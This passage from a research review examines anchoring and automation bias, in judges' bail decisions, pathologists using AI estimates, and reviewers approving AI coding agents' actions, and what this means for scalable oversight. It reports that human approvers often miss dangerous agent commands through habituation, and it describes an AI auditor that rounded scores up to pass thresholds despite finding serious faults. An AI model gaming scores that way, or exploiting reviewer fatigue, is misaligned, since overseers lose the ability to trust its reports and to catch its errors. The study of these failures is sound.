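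It also found that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. For example, young people reoffend more, which raises their scores, but a judge may also think them less to blame. Giving a young burglar a short sentence despite a high score could reflect a poor prediction or a reasonable view of what the burglar deserves.

In *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac report that many judges ignored the recommendations and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them.

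Anchoring alone can't easily explain why the effect faded. Each new case brings a new recommendation, and years of experience as a judge did little to weaken anchoring in the vignette experiments. If judges could return to their old habits, they probably chose at least part of the early change.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one judges respond to. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk levels when a law added the recommendation in June 2011. Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level.

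The simplest comparison is between low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation against money bail, and high-risk defendants, who did not. Relative to the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. This is a large effect, but judges still required money in more than half of the cases with a recommendation against it. They could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

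The comparison may exaggerate the recommendation's effect, because some judges hadn't asked for the risk level until the law required it. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law took effect, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Only they had the recommendation, but they also had a milder label ("moderate" instead of "high") and were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. The differences in label and convictions existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

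That still assumes judges always heard the label before the law. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests judges had been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. With this correction, the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16 percent of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

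The label had a 9.9-point effect even though one point on the checklist barely changes a defendant's risk. This doesn't show that judges were irrational, because they never heard the checklist score, and a typical "low" defendant is safer than a typical "moderate" one.

Albright's other check used people charged with a misdemeanour, a minor crime, who had no risk factors. After the law, the share of them released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent. Information about risk is a poor explanation for this rise, because judges had little need of software to recognise these people as low risk.

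The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law. The law also had about 110 sections, and although Albright excluded offences for which police were to stop making arrests, another provision could have affected bail. A study by Hausman, which Albright cites, supports the same conclusion. Release rates in U.S. immigration detention fell by half after the agency removed its release recommendations, but its risk predictions changed at the same time.

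### Cover against blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. If the judge keeps the same person in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe. A judge who followed the legislature's recommendation can share the blame for a bad release. In a slightly simplified form of Albright's model, the judge requires money when:

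chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that bail keeps the person in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

Suppose a judge estimates a 20 percent chance of misconduct if a defendant is released, and counts the blame for misconduct as 10 units. Bail would keep half of such defendants in jail, and the judge counts each jailing as 3 units. The expected downside is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units for release and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units for bail, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 6 units, the expected downside of release falls to 1.2 units, and the judge chooses release even though the estimated risk is still 20 percent.

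Following a recommendation to avoid blame is quite different from anchoring, because the judge knows what the recommendation does and uses it. Kentucky's recommendation was also an action rather than a number, so it isn't an anchor in the strict sense. If judges want protection from blame, the recommendation should matter more when the public is watching, and it should influence even a judge who hears it only after privately deciding. Anchoring should occur even when nobody will learn of the decision. Blame can't easily explain the German vignette results, because nobody criticises a judge for the sentence given to a fictional shoplifter.

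*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The timing fits fear of blame better than anchoring, since an approaching election doesn't change how a recommendation affects memory or attention. But before an election, judges may become tougher on dangerous-looking defendants with or without a recommendation.

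Albright also gives anecdotes. Judges in New York City have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

The evidence that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame is suggestive, but Albright tests this explanation against only one alternative, that recommendations inform judges about risk. Other explanations would also predict the rise in release. Judges may have respected the legislature's view of how much risk to accept, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Stevenson's finding that the effect faded over time is also hard to explain by blame, because the law's protection didn't expire.

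Fear of blame doesn't determine every decision. In Dane County, judges given a printed recommendation of cash bail still released the defendant 48 percent of the time, which exposed them to the same criticism that Milwaukee's district attorney faced. In Utah, judges rejected 72 percent of the recommendations to release, despite the protection from blame that these offered. Local habits seem to have mattered more than the recommendation in both places.

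### Is a judge with an algorithm better than the algorithm alone?

If judges override so often, it matters whether they choose the right cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied this in a court system that told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes it harder to defend a bad override as serving some other purpose. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it did. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random, so whatever they thought they had noticed about the defendant did little to help them predict misconduct. The other 10 percent of judges did at least as well as the algorithm.

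One possible cause is that judges react to things irrelevant to the case. Albright reports that Angelova and colleagues also found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

The result in Dane County was nearly the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the court had followed every recommendation, it would have required cash bail from many more people who didn't need it, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. Whether the judges did better than the tool alone depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, they did better if a needless demand for cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also used Llama 3, a language model, to generate decisions from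 the same facts, and these too were harsher and less accurate than the judges' decisions.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the score from the recommendation based on it. Dane County's rules produced a recommendation of cash bail in 36 percent of cases, but only 25 percent of defendants were later accused of a new crime, and 5 percent of a violent one. A more lenient cut-off might have performed much better with the same scores. The Dane County judges may therefore have improved on a badly chosen cut-off, while most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made poor choices about which defendants to treat as exceptions. An often-cited estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that letting an algorithm with a good ranking of defendants make bail decisions could reduce jail populations by 42 percent with no increase in crime.

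There is weak evidence from Utah that judges notice some real risks. Among defendants who were recommended for release but whose judges never saw the recommendation, 14.0 percent of those given cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those released. However, this is a raw comparison, and cash bail itself may have changed how people behaved.

So human review is not reliably better or worse than the algorithm alone. It helped where the recommendations were too harsh and the judges were not. It did harm where judges made exceptions for people who were neither safer nor more dangerous than the algorithm predicted. Combining the strengths of both is also hard. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a rule on when Dane County's judges should adopt the recommendation, and the best one they found was to adopt it only for defendants who had fairly high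 scores and the flag for violence. On the most cautious assumptions, this rule would still have reduced the share of mistaken decisions, but only by 0.4 percentage points.

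## What happens when an AI gives the first answer?

The trials of risk scores in Wisconsin and Utah compared different defendants, so they can't show how much a score changed a judge's decision in any one case. Researchers who study AI advice can ask the same person to judge the same case twice, once alone and once with the AI's answer. In many tasks they also know the right answer, which a court never does. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had both advantages and also included a time limit.

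### Pathologists with an AI's estimate in view

Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. If a sample contains too few tumour cells, a genetic test can miss a mutation, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ.

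The AI was a working image-recognition system. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and then used it on images from three collections, so its mistakes were realistic. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts saw its estimate and marks on the cells it had detected. They worked against a 10-second countdown for half the images in each round.

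| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgments overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

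The two weights come from a regression that predicts each final answer from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Over all 560 answers, the weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so the experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own. For the same first estimate, the final answer was about 4.4 points higher when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher.

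To count reversals, the researchers used a cut-off of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. In 67 of the 560 answers, the expert switched to the AI's side of the cut-off. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases, 7 percent of all answers, as automation bias. That rate is close to the 6 to 11 percent that a 2012 review found in other medical specialties.

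The 7 percent is a share of all answers, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so it understates how often experts gave way when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Even a moderate shift toward the AI's number, well short of blind acceptance, can reverse a correct yes-or-no decision. An expert who first says 20 percent, sees the AI's 40 percent and gives it a weight of 0.44 ends up near 29 percent, which is on the wrong side of the cut-off if the true value is 20.

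The countdown did not make reversals more frequent, but with only 19 reversals in each condition, the data can't rule out a rise or fall of about four percentage points. The reversals under the countdown were further from the truth, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They did not test the difference in error for significance because there were so few cases. The errors varied so widely that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p is roughly 0.2).

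### How much of the AI's weight was bias?

Rosbach and colleagues treat any positive weight on the AI's estimate as anchoring. The result is less clear if anchoring means moving further towards the estimate than the information in it justifies. The AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so it was probably about as accurate as the experts. If two sources are independent and equally accurate, the justified weight on each is 0.5, which is slightly more than the experts gave the AI.

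The experts also seem to have told good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. The 0.30 is the study's best evidence of bias, because the marks on the image gave experts a chance to see where the AI had miscounted. But they may not have been able to spot every error, in which case it was sensible to rely somewhat on a generally useful system.

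Part of the increase under time pressure may be sensible too. The typical error of the experts' own estimates was 13.6 points without a countdown and 15.3 with one, which is a reason to rely more on the AI when time is short. Suppose the AI's typical error was also 13.6 points. Using average errors as a rough stand-in for squared ones, the justified weight on the AI's estimate then rises by 0.06, from 0.50 to 15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) = 0.56. The actual weight rose by 0.07.

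The two-week gap between rounds is also a problem, because people who look at the same image twice rarely give exactly the same number, even without advice. Some of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway, and a control group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how many. The regression has the same weakness. A second look can bring an expert closer to the truth, and because the AI's estimate is also related to the truth, the regression attributes some of that improvement to the AI. The countdown made the first estimates less reliable, which would increase this error and make the AI seem more influential under time pressure.

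The researchers' significance test for time pressure doesn't remove this doubt. It used a measure of reliance that ignores direction:

reliance = distance from first estimate to final answer / (distance from first estimate to final answer + distance from AI's estimate to final answer)

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), but less consistent answers under the countdown could raise this measure without any extra influence from the AI. If an expert's first answer is 40 percent, the AI's is 60, and the expert's final answer is 30, the expert has moved away from the AI, yet reliance is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25.

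More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each level of experience on a four-level scale, or by 0.18 from the lowest (under 5 years) to the highest (over 15 years). But only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience, and the experienced ones may also have rejected more good advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. In the experiments on judges, experience made little difference, possibly because judges can't check whether a sentence was slightly too long, while pathologists often learn whether a reading was right.

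The participants came from an existing professional network and may not represent the field. They had no clinical information about the patients. They also worked against a countdown on each image, whereas pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

### Lay people against the clock

Two earlier experiments tested how time pressure affects people without professional training. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as weekly study hours and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They had practised on 15 students, and the researchers had told them the AI was 85 percent accurate.

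Each worker then judged 36 students, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. The workers disagreed with these false predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Each extra second raised the disagreement rate by about one percentage point. This estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 1.8 points, because each worker saw only two false predictions at each time limit.

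Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring that fades with time, but nobody did the task under the same time limits without the AI. In a pass-or-fail task, workers who ignored the AI would disagree with a false prediction whenever they were right, so they would produce the same result if they were right 48 percent of the time at 10 seconds and 67 percent at 25. This is unlikely, because the workers disagreed with only about 10 percent of the unaltered predictions, however much time they had, so they weren't simply guessing when hurried. They seem to have followed the AI by default and used any extra time to notice when it was wrong.

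Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to solve logic puzzles by choosing a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant adopted. Participants under time pressure had a 60-second clock for each puzzle. It turned red when the time ran out, but they could still answer.

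In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Among those who saw the recommendation before answering, overreliance was 51 percent without the clock and 56 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Their average time per puzzle fell from 48 to 39 seconds, and their accuracy score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.72. But people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

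The second experiment avoided this by assigning each of 316 people to only one of the two conditions for 20 minutes. This time, time pressure significantly increased overreliance when the AI answered first (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, these participants were also faster than those who had to answer before seeing the recommendation, and about as accurate. Copying the AI meant accepting some errors they could have caught, but it saved time and gave them correct answers on other puzzles.

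Swaroop and colleagues also found that overreliance was fairly stable, and participants who copied bad recommendations in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In earlier trials of the task, many people said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. An average weight of about 0.5 could therefore come from a group in which hardly anyone gives the AI half the weight. Imhoff and Nickolaus's law students seemed to split in a similar way, between the prosecution's demand and the defence's.

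These results appear to conflict with Röseler and colleagues' experiments, in which time limits did not increase anchoring. But they fit the earlier suggestion that a deadline matters mainly when it stops people from using the information in front of them. In these studies, that information was a puzzle, a student's record or a tissue image.

### Other results with professionals

Few experiments have tested how professionals use AI advice under time pressure, and experiments on decision aids in general have found conflicting effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and others that found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and work by Rieger and Manzey that found less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which reliance rose or fell depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. Time pressure may reduce reliance because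 advice takes time to read, so someone in a hurry may skip it.

Without a time limit, professionals seem to rely on AI about as much as the pathologists did. In a study by Pálfi and others, general practitioners assessed patients' cancer risk with an algorithm's help, and their average weight of advice was 0.54. Logg and others found a weight of about 0.45 for algorithmic advice. Both figures are higher than the roughly 0.3 that people typically give to advice from other people, perhaps because they expect an algorithm to be consistent and objective.

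Levy and others' study of clinical annotation, as described by Swaroop and colleagues, suggests that extra time isn't always enough. Participants spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right. They may have sensed a problem without being able to find it.

### From a number to an approve button

Many people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, never see a number. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command, and the person approves or refuses it. A wrong approval therefore isn't anchoring in the strict sense.

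Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, is a more likely cause of careless approvals than anchoring. A score can anchor a reviewer on the first case, and a higher score should pull the judgment higher. Habituation, by contrast, should be absent at the first approval prompt and grow with the number of prompts, whatever they contain.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also separate anchoring from automation bias and from complacency, which is a loss of vigilance toward a system that usually works. They define anchoring more broadly, as a greater tendency to agree with an AI's decision when people see it before making their own. They argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it, so overseeing a system gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. This is a position paper with no new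 data. In most records, skill loss would be hard to distinguish from habituation because both increase with use.

### Code reviewers over seven months

The largest record of such a shift comes from software. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another person usually reviews before it takes effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin during seven months of 2025, writing 11,429 reviews in total. Reviewers could approve the pull request, request changes, or only comment, and most often they only commented.

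Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. The average reviewer approved 30.5 percent of pull requests in the early half and 36.6 percent in the late half. About half of the reviewers (52 percent) became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change. The researchers also divided the reviews into ten groups by how many the person had already done:

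| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The split into halves is safer than the table because it compares each reviewer with their own earlier behaviour. In the table, the latest tenth may give more weight to the people who did the most reviews.

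The reviewers may have grown careless, or they may have learned that the agents' work was good. Yu and colleagues tried several ways to tell which had happened. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the later ones weren't obviously easier. A regression for each reviewer linked approval more closely to the number of reviews done than to the date. This evidence is limited because a reviewer's count rises over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

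Comparison with human-written code rules out a general drift toward leniency. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of AI agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of people's in the same projects. By June, they were approving agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often than people's, partly because approval of people's had fallen to 29.1 percent. We would expect a rise specific to agents if reviewers were becoming habituated to them, but also if the agents were improving.

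Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. This makes it unlikely that a single improving product caused the rise. Improvement in all the agents could still explain it, since all four of the main agents received updates that year.

Yu and colleagues put most weight on the comments. People whose approval rate rose more also tended to reduce their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, so they take the drop in comments as a sign of habituation. But a comment usually records a fault or a question, not how closely the reviewer looked. If the code had fewer faults, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less, producing the same correlation.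 A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly check its work less.

The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that the queue grew longer while active reading time fell, but the records don't show how long anybody spent on the code. Their study shows that approval rose and written criticism fell, but not whether reviewers missed more faults, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

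### Catching a planted danger

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt, the message in which its coding agent, Claude Code, asks a person to approve a command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

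Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, as habituation predicts. Better agent performance can't explain the drop, because the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared.

Selection might explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say it timed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click through quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. About 83 percent of testers missed the danger even early in a session, so habituation within the session can't account for most of the failure. Some testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, while others may not have understood the command or may have cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

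The company used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people perform badly. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and people refused only six commands that it would have allowed. But people would probably have done better outside the test environment, on their own code, where a mistake could destroy their work.

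### How often people say yes

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in everyday use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is poor evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved about 99 percent of the requests it received from the company's coding agent, Codex, although it refused around 90 percent of the dangerous actions in a test of overeager behaviour. An automated reviewer doesn't get bored, so its approval rate must reflect the requests.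 Trębacz and colleagues name reviewer fatigue as a risk but give no approval rate for people.

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of single commands, so they are evidently willing to resist a good deal of what it proposes. But plans involve choices on which people reasonably differ, so users would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read every prompt carefully. Reading a plan carefully also protects a user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

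Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command that begins with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do. The 97 percent therefore covers only the prompts that people still chose to see. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding tools, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, though they give no figures.

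Some users who switch off approval prompts supervise the agent in a different way, so switching them off isn't necessarily careless. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study.

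Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Habituation alone would not lead people to interrupt more. But a user who has turned off the approval prompts can stop an agent only by interrupting it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

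## What does the court evidence predict for reviewers in scalable oversight?

Most schemes for scalable oversight give the reviewer a score, a verdict or an argument from an AI. The court evidence can therefore at least suggest what to expect from reviewers, although an approve button alone shows them no number.

### Where reviewers meet the AI's answer

In AI-assisted rating, a person scores an output after seeing another AI's assessment of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant could show them its search results, the quotations it had picked as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. This scheme is the most like a presentence report, which also combines facts with a recommendation.

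In a critique scheme, an AI lists an output's faults, with or without a score. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser, an AI that argues for one answer whether or not that answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also includes versions in which the judge sees only the answer, or the answer and a critic's opening speech, to separate the effect of the criticism from that of the later exchange.

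An AI can also grade everything while people audit a sample of its grades. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), human auditors confirmed 261 of the 272 AI verdicts they checked (96 percent). They compared each item with the recorded verdict, and in all 11 disagreements they differed from the AI by one step of severity. This result could mean that the AI graded well, or that the auditors started from its verdicts and adjusted too little.

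### What people do with wrong AI help

Jain and colleagues tested different displays on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. Without help, people correctly judged 71.3 percent of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5 percent of those it got wrong. When they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they correctly judged 86 percent of the first group but did significantly worse than unaided people on the second. Seeing the verdict with a confidence figure also made people worse where the AI was wrong, although the AI's confidence in these sentences never exceeded 62 percent. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people where the AI was right (79.3 percent) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0 percent).

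These results concern an AI whose reliability was not stated. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and an invented language. A model's help raised their accuracy from about 55 percent to 71 percent, still below the model's own 75 percent. They moved toward its answer less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Some caught the model contradicting itself, which may be harder with newer models.

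The second study gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research per question. They were right 73 to 74 percent of the time, and the AI was again right 75 percent. After the research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Selective accessibility would predict this if they mainly looked for facts that supported the answer they had already seen. Reviewers can evidently miss errors even when they aren't rushed.

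In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. On the questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's preferred answer was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to overreliance, but help should be less useful when it is wrong, and people who received wrong help did no worse than people who received none. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct, which is better evidence of anchoring.

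Two studies compared debate with a single adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) covered little-known scientific and technological developments and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

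| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. However, the debate group in Carro and colleagues' study started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a drift back toward that level. The single adviser was also designed to be wrong about half the time, so it is a poor stand-in for an AI that is usually right.

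The single-adviser sessions show that one AI adviser can lead many people to abandon a correct answer. When a wrong adviser contradicted people who had started with the correct answer, only 49.3 percent kept that answer. When a correct adviser contradicted people who had started out wrong, 74.7 percent changed their minds. About a tenth of people abandoned a correct answer even when a correct adviser agreed with them, so some of the switching was probably inconsistency rather than a response to the advice.

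### A model of a reviewer who leans on the AI

We can describe a reviewer who has seen an AI's score with one equation:

final score = w × AI score + (1 − w) × own score

The reviewer's "own score" is the score they would have given without seeing the AI's, and w is the weight they give the AI's score. If the reviewer writes down a score before seeing the AI's, w is the weight of advice. If w is the same for every output, it is also the pass-through.

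Suppose the AI scores an answer 8 out of 10, the reviewer would have scored it 5 alone, and the weight on the AI's score, w, is 0.4. The final score is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2. If the pass mark is 6, the answer passes, although the reviewer would have failed it without the AI. The same is true for any weight above one-third. The reviewer may still feel the review was critical, because the final score is almost two points below the AI's.

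A gap of this size between an AI's score and the quality of the work is realistic. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checked 23 research packages for planted faults. In 17 of them, it rounded its overall score up just enough to clear the acceptance threshold. It also tended to identify serious faults correctly but not lower the score as much as its instructions required. A reviewer who relied on the score would miss serious faults that the AI had already found.

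An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers gives a rough estimate of w. According to *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. Silicon Canals reports that teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague gave final marks that were on average 1.384 points from the fair mark. The gap was 22 percent larger among teachers told the mark came from an AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

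If all the teachers would have given 8 without seeing a mark, w was 1.384 / 3 = 0.46 for the colleague's mark and about 0.56 for the AI's. Most of the pull therefore came from the mark itself, and the AI label added a smaller pull that looks like automation bias. The estimate is rough because every teacher saw a mark, and some might not have given 8 without one. The stakes were also low, as each completed survey earned a charity €0.50. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, has a better design for measuring w because some of its teachers grade without an AI suggestion.

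### Why more reviewers don't remove the error

Companies often ask several people to score the same output and take the average or the majority view. This works well when people make different mistakes, because one reviewer's harshness cancels another's leniency. But if they have all seen the same AI score, the average is:

average final score = w × AI score + (1 − w) × average own score

Suppose reviewers would give the answer in the example 5 on average without the AI, and 5 is the right score. Five reviewers with a w of 0.4 will give it about 6.2 on average, and so will 500. Adding reviewers reduces the error that comes from their own readings, but not the 1.2 points that come from the AI.

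The panel will also look more reliable than it is. If reviewers' own scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of their final scores will be 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The final scores agree more because they have all moved toward the same wrong number, yet agreement between reviewers is usually treated as a sign of quality. The problem is smaller in courts, because a mistaken worksheet in Maryland affected one defendant, while a fault in an AI grader can affect everything it grades.

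*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports something similar among 410 people who sorted quotations about vaccines and local problems by theme. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the main dataset, the majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's proposed labels when people had not seen the proposals, and 81 to 87 percent when they had. The share chosen by all five people rose from 8 to 38 percent when the interface highlighted the AI's labels in advance.

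The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels. Its score on a standard accuracy measure was 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions weren't necessarily wrong, since the task was subjective and they may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. But a company that graded its AI against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions would score it much higher than if it had used the labels of unaided people.

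Shared errors can also limit a debate panel, since every member reads the same arguments. In a study by Carro and colleagues, individual human judges were right about 61 percent of the time after a debate, and small groups that voted were right 62.5 percent of the time. If three judges with the same individual accuracy made errors independently, their majority vote should be right about 67 percent of the time, although the gap between 62.5 and 67 percent could easily be due to chance. Letting the judges discuss the question did not help either.

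Panels of AI judges have the same difficulty. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel's error varies:

panel variance ∝ e × (1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

Here K is the number of judges, e is how often each one errs, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the variance keeps falling as the panel grows, but if r is 0.5, even an infinitely large panel still has half the variance of a single judge. The best three-judge panel in the study was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

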